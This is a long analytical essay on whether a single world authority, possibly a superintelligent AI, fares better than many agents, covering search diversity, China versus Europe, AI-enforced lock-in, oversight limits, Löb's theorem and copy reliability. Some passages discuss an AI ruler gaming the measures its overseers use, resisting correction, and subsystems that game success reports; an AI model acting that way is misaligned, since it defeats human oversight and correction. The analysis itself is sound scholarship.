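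Their historical cases are also less one-sided than they seem. In 1954 an influential study appeared to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and research on the idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for bacteria in 1984. Diversity eventually saved the right answer, but medicine already had thousands of separate researchers, and most of them were stuck on the wrong answer for thirty years.

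Working together also has drawbacks. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues model people who can each learn only a limited amount. If there are ten fields, a specialist can learn ten times as much about one field as a generalist learns about each, but specialists in different fields share no knowledge and struggle to coordinate. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AIs to avoid most of the friction that people experience. That may be true, but an AI with enough memory could also know all ten fields well, and would then have less need for a team.

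A fair test would give a mixed team of models and a single model the same problems and the same computing power. The single model could use that power for repeated attempts, so the team would have to beat many attempts by the single model, not just one.

The result might also depend on the subject. Mathematics suits a lone searcher unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, while no program can check a constitution that way.

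Singer and Garzino Demo make one point that bears directly on who holds final power. If every agent answers to one cautious manager, that manager may suppress an unconventional idea before anyone can develop it. A singleton could employ a million different minds and still have this problem. Most of the other benefits they describe, however, don't depend on whether the team's members hold power or work for somebody who does.

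### Ten searchers or ten restarts

Suppose a searcher has a 10% chance of starting near the best peak and always climbs the nearest one. Ten independent searchers all miss the best peak with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so at least one of them finds it about 65% of the time. One searcher that starts afresh ten times has the same chance, because the chance depends only on the number of independent starts. It needs ten times as long, unless it can run ten copies of itself at once.

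A single mind has difficulty making its starts independent. Unlike a person, software can erase its memory of earlier attempts, but it still has the same training and habits of thought. Suppose that on half of all problems these habits keep it from searching the region that contains the best peak, and that on the other half each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The first attempt still succeeds 10% of the time, as before, but repeating it helps much less than it would if the attempts were independent.

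| Attempts | Chance of success if every start is independent | Chance of success with a lasting blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Ten separate agents with the same blind spot would also succeed only 45% of the time, so this is an argument for variety rather than for many holders of power. A single agent could get most of the way back to 65% by building minds with training data or an architecture different from its own, and taking their answers seriously when they disagreed with it.

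A lone searcher must also decide when to stop. If, after each failed attempt, it has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that it has found the best peak, its chance of finding that peak within ten attempts falls from 65% to 27%. Ten agents that decide separately are less vulnerable to this problem, because the other nine can keep searching when one stops too early. This is probably the strongest reason to expect many agents to get stuck less often. A singleton could gain the same advantage only by letting parts of its domain continue searches that it considered pointless.

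Although independent agents are more likely to find the best design, a singleton may be better at adopting it. If a better design has only a 50% chance of spreading among independent agents, their 65% chance of finding it gives them a 33% chance of all adopting it. A singleton that recognised the better design could adopt it everywhere at once, as Sweden did when it switched its traffic to the right side of the road.

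Restarting is also much easier in thought than in the world. An AI can abandon a failed proof and begin again, and lose almost nothing. A society that tries a new constitution for a century can't return to where it began, because people have died, built cities and used up resources. Ten such attempts in a row would take a thousand years, and each would inherit something from the one before. Ten regions could try ten constitutions in a single century, whether they were independent or had one ruler who allowed them to differ. A singleton might be able to simulate the constitutions instead, but its simulations could share its blind spots.

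### Islands inside one system

Engineers already build this kind of variety into single systems. According to Nahum, Bossert suggested in 1967 that programs that evolve solutions might do better if they divided their candidates into separate groups. Programmers have since used the method to design circuits, plan schedules and build trading models.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combines this method with a language model. The model writes short programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. The system keeps the programs on separate "islands". To get a new program for an island, it shows the model only programs from that island. At regular intervals, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a good program on a surviving island.

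FunSearch used this process to find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest previously known set had 496. A later system, AlphaEvolve (2025), also uses islands and combines a faster language model with a more capable one. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

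Both systems belong to one company and pursue whatever goal their users set, but they keep several lines of search separate for the same reason that Nahum restricted migration. They are good evidence that a single agent can organise a varied search, but weaker evidence that islands were responsible for the results, because the systems also relied on strong language models and a huge number of attempts.

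Singer and Garzino Demo are sceptical of diversity that comes from one model. They argue that when a model acts as its own critic, the critic will usually have the same gaps. But they also count random variation and assigned roles as useful kinds of diversity, and say that a team with different roles can gain the benefits "without having to use more than one underlying model". The two positions are compatible if separate roles help a model search the regions it can already reach, but searching the rest requires a differently built model. FunSearch partly avoids the problem because its evaluator is an ordinary program, which gives a bad idea a low score even if the model would rate it highly. However, an idea that the model would never generate won't appear on any of the islands.

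The method would be much harder to apply to societies. FunSearch can clear half its islands because they contain only programs. A singleton that ran its regions this way would need to decide which had failed and replace their institutions while people were living under them.

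## Ask what would correct a single order that has gone wrong

A singleton that let its regions try different ways of living would still have to judge the results, and its judgement might be at fault. When one state among many goes wrong, other states often help to correct it, whether or not they mean to. A singleton has no other states to do this, so any correction would have to come from inside.

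### Five corrections from outside

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, but he says a bad one would lack the outside forces that can correct a state when it is one of many. If such a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it. Others may invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Inventions and discoveries may arrive from abroad, and reformers and revolutionaries may copy better-run societies.

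It is hard to tell how much each of these has mattered. The forum post *Singleton* raises the question of whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen without the mass departure of their people, and whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France as a neighbour. According to the post, Britain might have done so faster without that neighbour.

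Suppose each of the five outside corrections has a 5% chance per decade of ending a bad government, as does reform from within. If all six work independently, half of all bad governments are gone within about 23 years. Without the five outside corrections, that takes about 135 years. If better surveillance also cuts the chance of internal reform to 0.5% per decade, it takes nearly 1,400 years.

But the same forces also act on good governments. An invader can replace a decent order with a worse one, and a decent singleton would be safe from that. Losing outside correction is therefore most dangerous when the order is likely to start out bad or turn bad later.

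Bostrom also mentions two drawbacks that have little to do with correction. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could start a terrible war. But he warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy.

### Rulers who never die

The worst case is a permanent tyranny. This would be an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody inside or outside can change any longer. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which the values of a singleton (Bostrom's term) run by a generally capable AI are locked in if they do not change over time.

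Past tyrants could not achieve this because they died, their successors wanted different things, and their staff sometimes turned on them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how AI could remove these limits. An upload of a ruler, or an AI that closely imitated one, need never die. If Stalin had had this technology in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. (Whether copies of an ambitious man would stay loyal to one another is a separate question.)

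A ruling group could also make its laws outlive it. It would train an AI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and give the AI authority over the army and the police, which might by then consist of machines. Copies stored in several places would protect the AI against accidents. As the working versions learned and changed, the group could reload the original to check that their goals still matched its own. MacAskill compares this check to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

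The ordinary inhabitants of such a world might not object either. Most would probably be AIs, and somebody would choose their preferences. A dictator could make them sincerely approve of the regime, and would then hardly need to spy on them.

All this assumes that people know how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. If they don't, the lock might fail, or it might preserve goals nobody wanted.

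A regime can secure permanent power in stages. A government that is fairly sure of ten years in power can use them to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% risk of losing power in the first ten years, and each later term is twice as long as the last but half as risky. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% every ten years, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting a century.

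*Singleton* suggests, from a self-described informal look at history, that dictatorships are not very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. It mentions regimes that improved from within, including the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, China after Mao's and France after the fall of Robespierre. But the first two changes followed a ruler's death and the third came when Robespierre's own colleagues turned on him, neither of which would threaten an undying ruler served by loyal machines.

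The post also proposes studying isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted foreign contact from the 1630s and kept the peace for more than two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand trade, and within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen. Japan had serious internal problems by then, so the ships were not the only cause, but a singleton would have no outside power to put that kind of pressure on it.

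In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point of his own argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it lacked an in-depth technical report. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote a long report, which MacAskill draws on. It makes the mechanism clearer, but nobody has built or tested a system that works this way.

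A multi-agent civilisation could get locked in too. Individual countries could each install an AI that enforces their laws forever, or sign treaties that AIs enforce. If defence became much easier than attack, each country could keep the territory it held at that point. A tyranny in one of these countries might be just as permanent as a world tyranny, but people elsewhere would escape it, and some of its subjects might get out.

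### Overseers who cannot follow the reasoning

A well-meaning singleton might ask the people it governs to correct it, but they might be unable to if it were a superintelligent AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares such a ruler with a central bank, whose power voters also do not directly control. A central bank publishes its reasoning, answers questions from legislators and can lose its leaders at the next round of appointments. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work, because legislators and their economists understand enough to judge whether the bank is doing its job.

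With a superintelligent ruler, all three checks depend on overseers who may not understand what they are looking at. Suppose each check misses a fifth of serious mistakes. If the misses are independent, fewer than one in a hundred serious mistakes will get past all three checks. But if the checks all miss the same mistakes because people cannot understand them, which is another common-cause failure, one in five will get through.

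People could ignore the ruler's reasoning and judge its results, as patients do with a good doctor. Rost thinks this is the most promising way to justify such a ruler's authority, but it becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. The ruler's actions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. The ruler could also predict which measures people will use and improve those instead of what they are meant to track.

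A ruler that could resist correction might still accept it. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He did so in sixteen days and resigned, although he could have stayed for six months. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him for refusing. A superintelligent AI would have to want to accept correction, or its builders would have to find a design it could not get around. Making it want correction means solving the alignment problem, and nobody has shown that such a design would work on a system that capable.

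Rost analyzes a single AI but allows that several AIs with different goals might check one another. These AIs could understand one another's reasoning even when people couldn't. This is a serious argument for having more than one superintelligent agent, although the agents could also be part of one government, as judges and ministers are.

### A culture that nothing tests

A civilisation can also go wrong without a tyrant or a mistake that anyone would notice. Hanson, who warned of too much competition in his model of space colonisation, worries about too little in *Our Big Oops*. He argues that human culture stays healthy only while cultures vary enough, and face enough pressure, for how quickly their surroundings change and how quickly they drift by themselves. He compares this to driving. A driver can handle a winding road, high speed or slow reactions up to a point, but the car leaves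 the road if too many of these get too bad.

| | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one elite world culture |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and disease | Health, wealth and peace, so cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
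| Internal drift | Customs that people were reluctant to change | Admiration for activists who change customs |

All four have moved in the wrong direction. Hanson excludes technology and business methods, because a firm can try a new method alone and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms that one person can't easily change, such as when to marry or what earns respect, and compares them to the features that define a whole species.

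A rough calculation shows how the four interact. Suppose that each century a tenth of healthy cultures pick up a harmful custom, and neighbours replace half of the cultures that have one. In the long run, about one culture in six has a harmful custom. If three-tenths pick one up and neighbours replace only a tenth, the share rises to three-quarters. A single world culture has no neighbours to replace it, so it keeps a harmful custom until its own members notice the harm and manage to change the custom.

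Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. If women average 1.5 children, when 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and after five generations the figure is about 19%. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would reach 13 billion in three centuries. Hanson compares them to the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by growing this fast. He then expects the new majority to become rich, peaceful and uniform, and to start drifting too.

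The forecast assumes that the groups will maintain their birth rates and retain their children as members for centuries. The earlier calculation about people switching groups shows how easily that assumption could fail. Hanson also lists mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine as possible signs of drift. These are much weaker evidence, because each has other plausible causes and people disagree about whether some of them are problems.

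*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom the drift is supposed to be a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as intended. Hanson fears losing things his own culture cares about, such as liberal values and several centuries of innovation, so he could simply say that his culture is shrinking and that this is bad. Hanson replied in the comments that this is his worry, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement too. He added that the fall of a global culture would probably be widely destructive.

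This reply clarifies the argument but also narrows it. "Maladaptive" means only that a culture tends to disappear, so an adaptive culture can still be horrible. Hanson is right that people who want their values to last need a culture that lasts, but it doesn't follow that they should welcome whatever selection favours.

The drift Hanson describes is also happening without a singleton. The world has about two hundred independent states, but their elites increasingly copy one another. The argument is therefore mainly about variety, like much of the case for many agents. A singleton could make things worse by ending the remaining rivalry between states, or better by protecting cultures that would otherwise merge. Hanson thinks splitting the world into many insular groups would help but would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation. A world authority might be able to enforce the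 split.

He says human-level AI would add selection pressure only if AIs were free to evolve cultures of their own. Many AIs that all learned from the same human elite might drift with that elite.

### Unified China and divided Europe

China and Europe are probably the closest history comes to a long test of one authority against many. According to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018), one authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300. After Rome fell, no empire held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades.

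Their model treats a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders threaten one end or both, and they do less damage farther from the frontier. One or two governments rule the line. Each chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to pay for, and the army gets weaker with distance from the capital. Rulers want to keep as much revenue as possible, but a revolution overthrows them if too few people are safe. The model shows which governments can cover their costs, but doesn't explain how governments arise.

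Two rival states arm against each other even without an outside enemy, when a single empire would need no army. This is wasteful, but the armies are useful if invaders come. Rival states may also, without intending to, protect more people than an empire would, since an empire protects only as many as it must to avoid a revolution.

Which arrangement lasts longer depends on where the threat comes from and how far an army can reach. In a simplified version, each threatened end of the line needs an army that arrives with strength 1. An army of size *M* costs *M*² and loses strength equal to *β* times the square of the distance it travels. The empire's capital is in the middle of the line, and each of the two states' capitals is a quarter of the line's length from its frontier. The table shows the total cost when invaders threaten both ends.

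| | Distance matters a lot (*β* = 4) | Distance matters less (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One empire | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Two states | 3.1 | 2.3 |

This leaves out the two states' spending on fighting each other. When only one end of the continent is under threat, an empire can move its capital closer to that end and pay for its army with the whole continent's taxes. If there are two states, the one at the frontier has only half of that revenue. Ko and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happened in China. China's worst enemies came from the northern steppe, while Europe's came from several sides. China's capital was usually in the north, far from most of its people.

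For a future singleton, the *β* column may matter more than the map. Orders and software cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, which favours one authority. A civilisation spread over many stars would face slow communication again, as Rome did, because its messages would take years to arrive.

The historical record mostly fits the model. In 1750 the average European paid about 58 grams of silver a year in tax, while the average person in China paid 12. But China's population also suffered deeper falls. It shrank by about a third, or 30 million people, during the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, and perhaps by another quarter when the Yuan dynasty fell in the fourteenth. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse, the Black Death. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, and two in Europe.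 Such old figures are very uncertain, but the two regions' population swings differed only after China had settled into unity and Europe into division.

Large setbacks can cancel out faster growth. If an empire's population grows 0.3% a year but loses a third of its people once every 300 years, it ends each 300-year period about 1.64 times as large as it began. Rival states that grow 0.2% a year and avoid such a loss end the same period 1.82 times as large as they began. Ko and colleagues suggest that repeated losses help explain why China, which came close to industrialising in the fourteenth century, did not industrialise first. Most technical knowledge was in people's heads, so it disappeared quickly when they died. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it applies less to a civilisation that keeps its knowledge on computers.

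Other historians emphasise innovation. Ko and colleagues cite Jared Diamond's claim that a single despot in China could halt innovation, and repeatedly did. They also cite Joel Mokyr's claim that many of Europe's most innovative thinkers took advantage of its competing states. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another, which is the third item on Bostrom's list.

The comparison has serious limits. It has only two cases, which also differed in their rivers, mountains, churches and civil services. China was also never a singleton, since its worst disasters usually involved invaders from the steppe. A singleton would have no outside invaders, so the danger would have to come from inside, through a rebellion or a breakdown of government. These also happened in China, and Ko and colleagues say their model can cover them.

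Europe's resilience also came with frequent wars between its states. Most generations lived through one, and the Thirty Years War killed about as many people as the worst wars in China. The data stop in 1800, before rivalries between European states led to two world wars. Europe recovered from those too, but its states had no nuclear weapons until after the second. A system of rivals that can survive dozens of wars fought with muskets might not survive one fought with the weapons of a superintelligence.

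### Whether orders weaken with age

If governments weaken as they age, even a bad singleton might eventually fall without outside help. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which studied hundreds of premodern states with methods that doctors use to study the risk of death. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. According to the website Resilience, the same pattern appeared in both databases they used.

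By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Suppose a two-hundred-year-old state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year. If that risk stays constant, the state has a 37% chance of lasting another two centuries. If the risk doubled as fast as a person's, the state would have less than one chance in ten thousand of lasting another fifty years.

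Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the early rise, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Their data do not show which of these is responsible. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says outside shocks are often just triggers, and their effect depends on conditions inside the society. If so, a singleton could decay even without enemies.

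*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reached a similar result in a simulation of farming societies. About 30% of all states broke down from within, and their neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, and all of them broke down from within. This happened largely because the model assumes that any state will eventually have more people seeking elite positions than it has positions to fill. A singleton whose officials are machines might not have that problem.

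The levelling-off may be partly due to fragile states ending before sturdy ones, which can keep the average risk among the survivors flat even while each of them is getting weaker. A civilisation can also outlast its states. Washington State University reports that Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, yet the empire survived until 1912 because a new dynasty took over each time.

Resource, the magazine of Scheffer's university, explains that the study left out states after 1800 partly because many still exist and partly because modern states work differently. Later evidence is mixed. *Cliophysics*, which studied African states, found that in some the risk started high, fell, and rose again with age, while others followed different patterns. None of these states had an AI that could check its own original copy for changes. That technology might keep a good singleton from decaying,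 but it would also remove decay as one of the last natural limits on a bad one.

### Variety by permission

Bostrom answers that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies, so that some remain healthy if others fail. This would restore several of the five corrections, but mainly for the regions.

| Correction | Can it correct a bad region? | Can it correct a bad centre? |
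|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | Yes, other regions may do better | No, the centre has no competitor |
| Invasion or intervention | Yes, the centre can step in | No |
| Emigration | Yes, if people are free to move | No, there is nowhere outside to go |
| Imported ideas | Yes | Only from its own regions, and only if it listens |
| The example of neighbours | Yes | Only from its own regions, and only if it listens |

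The last two rows matter most. Suppose the centre bans a certain kind of AI research but exempts one region, and after fifty years that region is healthier and richer than the rest. The centre now has good evidence that it was wrong. It may learn from this, but it may also decide that the region was lucky, that the danger hasn't appeared yet, or that the region's success is encouraging people the centre distrusts.

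Even a well-meaning centre needs some doubt about its own views to tolerate such a region. Suppose an exemption does 1 unit of harm if the centre is right, and 30 units of good if the region is right and everyone can copy it. A centre that is 95% sure it is right expects 0.95 units of harm and 1.5 of good, so it allows the exemption. At 99%, it expects 0.99 units of harm and only 0.3 of good, so it refuses. An overconfident centre would therefore shut down the experiments most likely to show that it was overconfident. A ruler who cared mainly about staying in power would have even less reason to allow them, since the gain would go to everyone else.

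The singleton could bind itself in advance, while it was still unsure. Its constitution might guarantee that people can move between regions, that regions can publish their results, and that the arrangement ends unless the regions renew it every twenty years. An AI capable of enforcing a tyrant's laws could also enforce these guarantees. The founders would have to choose them carefully, because mistakes would be equally hard to correct. They would also need measures of success that the centre could not later redefine in its own favour.

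Rost describes a weak version of such a guarantee in the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to member states. If a third of their votes support the objection, the European Commission must review the proposal, though it may still go ahead. This first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support among governments. The objection may have worked only because the parliaments had powerful allies.

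A region that wanted more than a right to object would need something the centre could not easily take away, such as its own energy supply or control over some of the machines that enforce the law. That would make its freedom much safer, but also make the world less of a singleton and give the region the means to fight.

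## Ask whether one agent would stay one

A singleton that gives a region its own machines and energy supply has deliberately divided some of its power. It might also split into several agents unintentionally. If such a split were inevitable, a world that chose one agent would end up with many anyway, perhaps after a war between them.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay by the magazine's editor-at-large Wolf Tivy, argues that any singleton is bound to split. To last, a singleton would have to keep its original goals and remain a single agent, and Tivy expects it to fail at both. Either failure could happen without the other. A singleton might change its goals completely and still act as one agent, or split into halves that want the same thing but disagree about how to get it.

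### The case for a break-up

Tivy argues that a value system that succeeds changes the world, and so undermines the assumptions behind it. His example is liberty. Americans understood it fairly clearly in the eighteenth century, but he thinks its success has made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful. A superintelligence would change the world much faster. If its goal were to protect people, it would soon have to decide whether an upload is a person, and whether a thousand copies of that upload are a thousand people.

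This is a good reason to expect a singleton's goals to change, but a weaker reason to expect it to split. Americans have changed their minds about liberty many times and mostly remained one country, though a dispute over whose liberty counted helped cause a civil war. Whether a singleton would split depends largely on whether it can settle such questions for all its parts at once, as a supreme court does.

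Tivy also argues that a large agent needs specialised parts, which acquire their own interests. Armies, spy agencies, industries and cities all have their own politics, even when their members agree about ultimate values. The problem gets worse when only a full-scale trial can settle a disagreement. Suppose a singleton can't tell whether to rely on ordinary factories or self-replicating nanotechnology (tiny machines that build copies of themselves). If it tries both, the two systems will compete for space and materials.

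Government departments fight over budgets partly because officials have careers and salaries to protect. A machine singleton could build parts that want only what the whole wants, and such a part would shut down if a rival method worked better. But it might make an honest mistake about which method works better. And if the centre gives more resources to parts that report success, the singleton will gradually fill up with parts that are good at reporting success, whatever their original goals.

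In 2026 a participant in an online forum argued more generally that a single ruler still faces selection among its parts. The British Empire was inventive enough to help start the Industrial Revolution, but it later stagnated and dissolved, and its former parts kept competing. On this view, even the ruler of a galaxy would have to cope with errors, repairs, distant descendants and surprises, and would fall apart unless it kept becoming more capable.

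Britain is a poor test of this because it had outside rivals and lost most of its empire after two exhausting wars against them. It also couldn't check what its officials really wanted. A singleton that controls all copying could weaken selection among its parts by limiting how much they differ and how fast each kind spreads. But it can't make them all alike without giving up the varied experiments that might help it escape a local optimum.

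Tivy, though, sees the lack of outside rivals as a danger. He thinks minds and states are united only while they act together against outside resistance, so the factions within a world ruler would turn on one another. This fits the simulation in which all the largest empires broke down from within, but that simulation was built on the assumption that too many people would compete for elite positions. A common enemy often unites people, but a group can also hold together without one, as the cells of a healthy body do.

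### What Löb's theorem rules out

Tivy's remaining argument is mathematical. An agent that rewrites its own code needs some assurance that the new version will pursue the old goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, worked on this problem for years. Its *New report* (2015) says that keeping self-improving AI in line with human interests depends partly on the AI reasoning reliably about its own future versions. Tivy thinks theorems by Kurt Gödel, Martin Löb and others suggest that no agent can have this assurance.

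Löb's theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of rules for proving statements. It applies to those that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If □*P* stands for "the system proves *P*", the theorem is:

- if the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

The formula □*P* → *P* means "if the system proves *P*, then *P* is true". A system that proved this formula for every *P* would also prove every *P*, including 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are sound. Taking *P* to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

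An AI that acts only after proving that an action is safe might want to build a cleverer successor with the same rule. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, because an AI that could foresee them all would hardly need the successor. Instead, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same formal system, that system would have to prove its own soundness, which is impossible by Löb's theorem. The AI could approve a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than its parent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent.

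However, the theorem limits what an agent can prove, not how it will behave. An honest person may never lie, even though she can't prove that she won't. An AI that insisted on proof would probably refuse to change, so it would be more likely to stagnate than to break up. Rival AIs that wanted proof of one another's promises could run into similar trouble, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer many agents.

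Two papers offer ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two infinite sequences of agents. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and the agents' ability to prove things never falls below a chosen level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this.

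An agent can also settle for probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to do so. They then prove that, under demanding conditions, an agent that maximises expected value never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their most realistic result requires that each modification can change only one of the agent's choices. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be before knowing what it will choose, like a chess player who knows the value of her next move before she has found it.

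Tivy writes that MIRI and others have given up on this research, which is partly true. When Demski advertised for helpers in *Seeking Collaborators*, he knew of nobody else from the earlier effort still working on the problem. He had also lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough. But his *understanding trust project update* of January 2026 reports that he worked with four new people in 2025 and planned to continue.

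### Upgrades that pass every test

A similar limit applies to any automatic check on upgrades. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. If such a checker existed, somebody could write an upgrade that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if approved and well if rejected. Either decision would be wrong. Keeping the checker secret makes this upgrade harder to find, but it still exists. A checker that approves only upgrades proven to be improvements can avoid ever approving a bad one, but it will reject infinitely many good ones.

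These are worst cases, and a singleton could use tests with a time limit instead. Moser and colleagues show that such tests work by their own standard but can still let quality decline. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each upgrade makes it solve one task in time but fail another that it used to solve slowly.

| Upgrades accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
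|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every upgrade passes, although nobody is cheating. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss. A singleton might lose goals this way if their benefits took centuries to appear, because its yearly tests would never detect those benefits. But if all its parts adopted each upgrade together, it would remain one agent even as its values drifted.

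### A billion copies

A singleton could stay unified by copying the same goals into all its parts, which would then have little to fight about. Computers can copy software almost perfectly. Bostrom points to error-correcting codes, which store extra information so that a computer can detect and repair damage. Suppose a mind takes up a thousand trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. A single stored version would contain about a billion errors. If the computer stores three versions and takes the majority value for each bit, about three thousand errors remain. With five versions, there are probably none. Bostrom also suggests encrypting the instructions of self-replicating machines, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy a machine instead of creating a mutant.

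Keeping minds alike after copying is much harder, because the copies learn different things. Bostrom suggests that a mind about to change itself could appoint a copy as overseer, with the authority to reverse any change it judges to be for the worse. He also imagines permanently binding promises. These might rely on technology for scanning minds and controlling their motivations, but nobody can yet inspect an AI's goals thoroughly enough for that.

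Agents with identical goals can still fail to cooperate if they lack a shared plan. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. On its second turn, if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it chose green before, pressing red earns more on average. Two copies that cannot communicate could end up with $5 in the same way, although both want the $10.

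The copies also need to be extremely reliable. By the formula for at least one failure, if a singleton has a billion copies and wants no more than a 1% chance that any of them defects, each copy's risk of defecting can be only about 1 in 100 billion. Testing could hardly establish this, since 95% confidence would require about 300 billion trials without a defection.

That calculation assumes that the copies defect independently. If one shared flaw made them all defect together, a 1% risk for each copy would mean only a 1% chance that any of them defected. But all billion would then defect at once, so the singleton would still be one agent, but with different goals.

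The calculation also assumes that one defector is enough to end the singleton, but good policing can make up for a great deal of imperfect copying. If the loyal copies stop all but one in ten thousand defectors, each copy's risk of defecting can rise to 1 in 10 million. About a hundred copies would then defect, with only a 1% chance that any of them succeeded.

### How a body keeps its cells together

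Living bodies rely on both. A human has roughly three trillion cells with a nucleus, and about one person in five develops cancer at some point. If each of those cells had the same independent chance of starting a cancer, that chance would be about 1 in 13 trillion. This is more than a hundred times lower than the failure chance the singleton's copies need to achieve, and it would be lower still if we counted the cells that the body replaces during a lifetime.

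Part of the explanation is what biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. Each body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells start with the same genes. A skin cell that outgrows its neighbours normally gains nothing in the long run, because its descendants die with the body, while eggs and sperm pass the genes on. *Myxococcus* bacteria lack this protection when they gather into a fruiting body, because the group may already include cheaters.

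Bodies also control their cells. A protein called p53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it destroy itself, and immune cells kill many abnormal cells that escape this control. Similar controls apply to genes. Each egg or sperm normally has an equal chance of receiving either of an animal's two versions of a gene. Some genes break this rule. In mice, a cluster of genes called the *t* haplotype can reach more than 90% of a male carrier's offspring instead of half, even though inheriting it from both parents often kills mice or makes males sterile.

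Cancer shows what happens when the controls fail. Cells in a tumour mutate, and those that divide faster or hide from the immune system leave more descendants. Drugs that kill most of the tumour may leave resistant cells to regrow it. Immune cells, which help control cancer, can also become cancerous themselves, as in some leukaemias and lymphomas. One cancer arose in a dog thousands of years ago and still spreads from dog to dog.

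Larger animals do not necessarily get more cancer. Elephants have far more cells than people but do not get correspondingly more cancer, and they have about twenty copies of the gene for p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, where people have one. This suggests that policing can improve as a system grows. But these defences evolved through selection among countless animals, most of which have no descendants today, and a singleton would have no population of earlier singletons to learn from.

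Bodies also mostly need their defences only until they have raised offspring. Each new body starts again from one cell, leaving most of its parents' damaged cells behind. A singleton could imitate this by regularly rebuilding its parts from one verified original. It would then have to throw away what the parts had learned, or inspect that knowledge and decide what to keep.

### When messages take years

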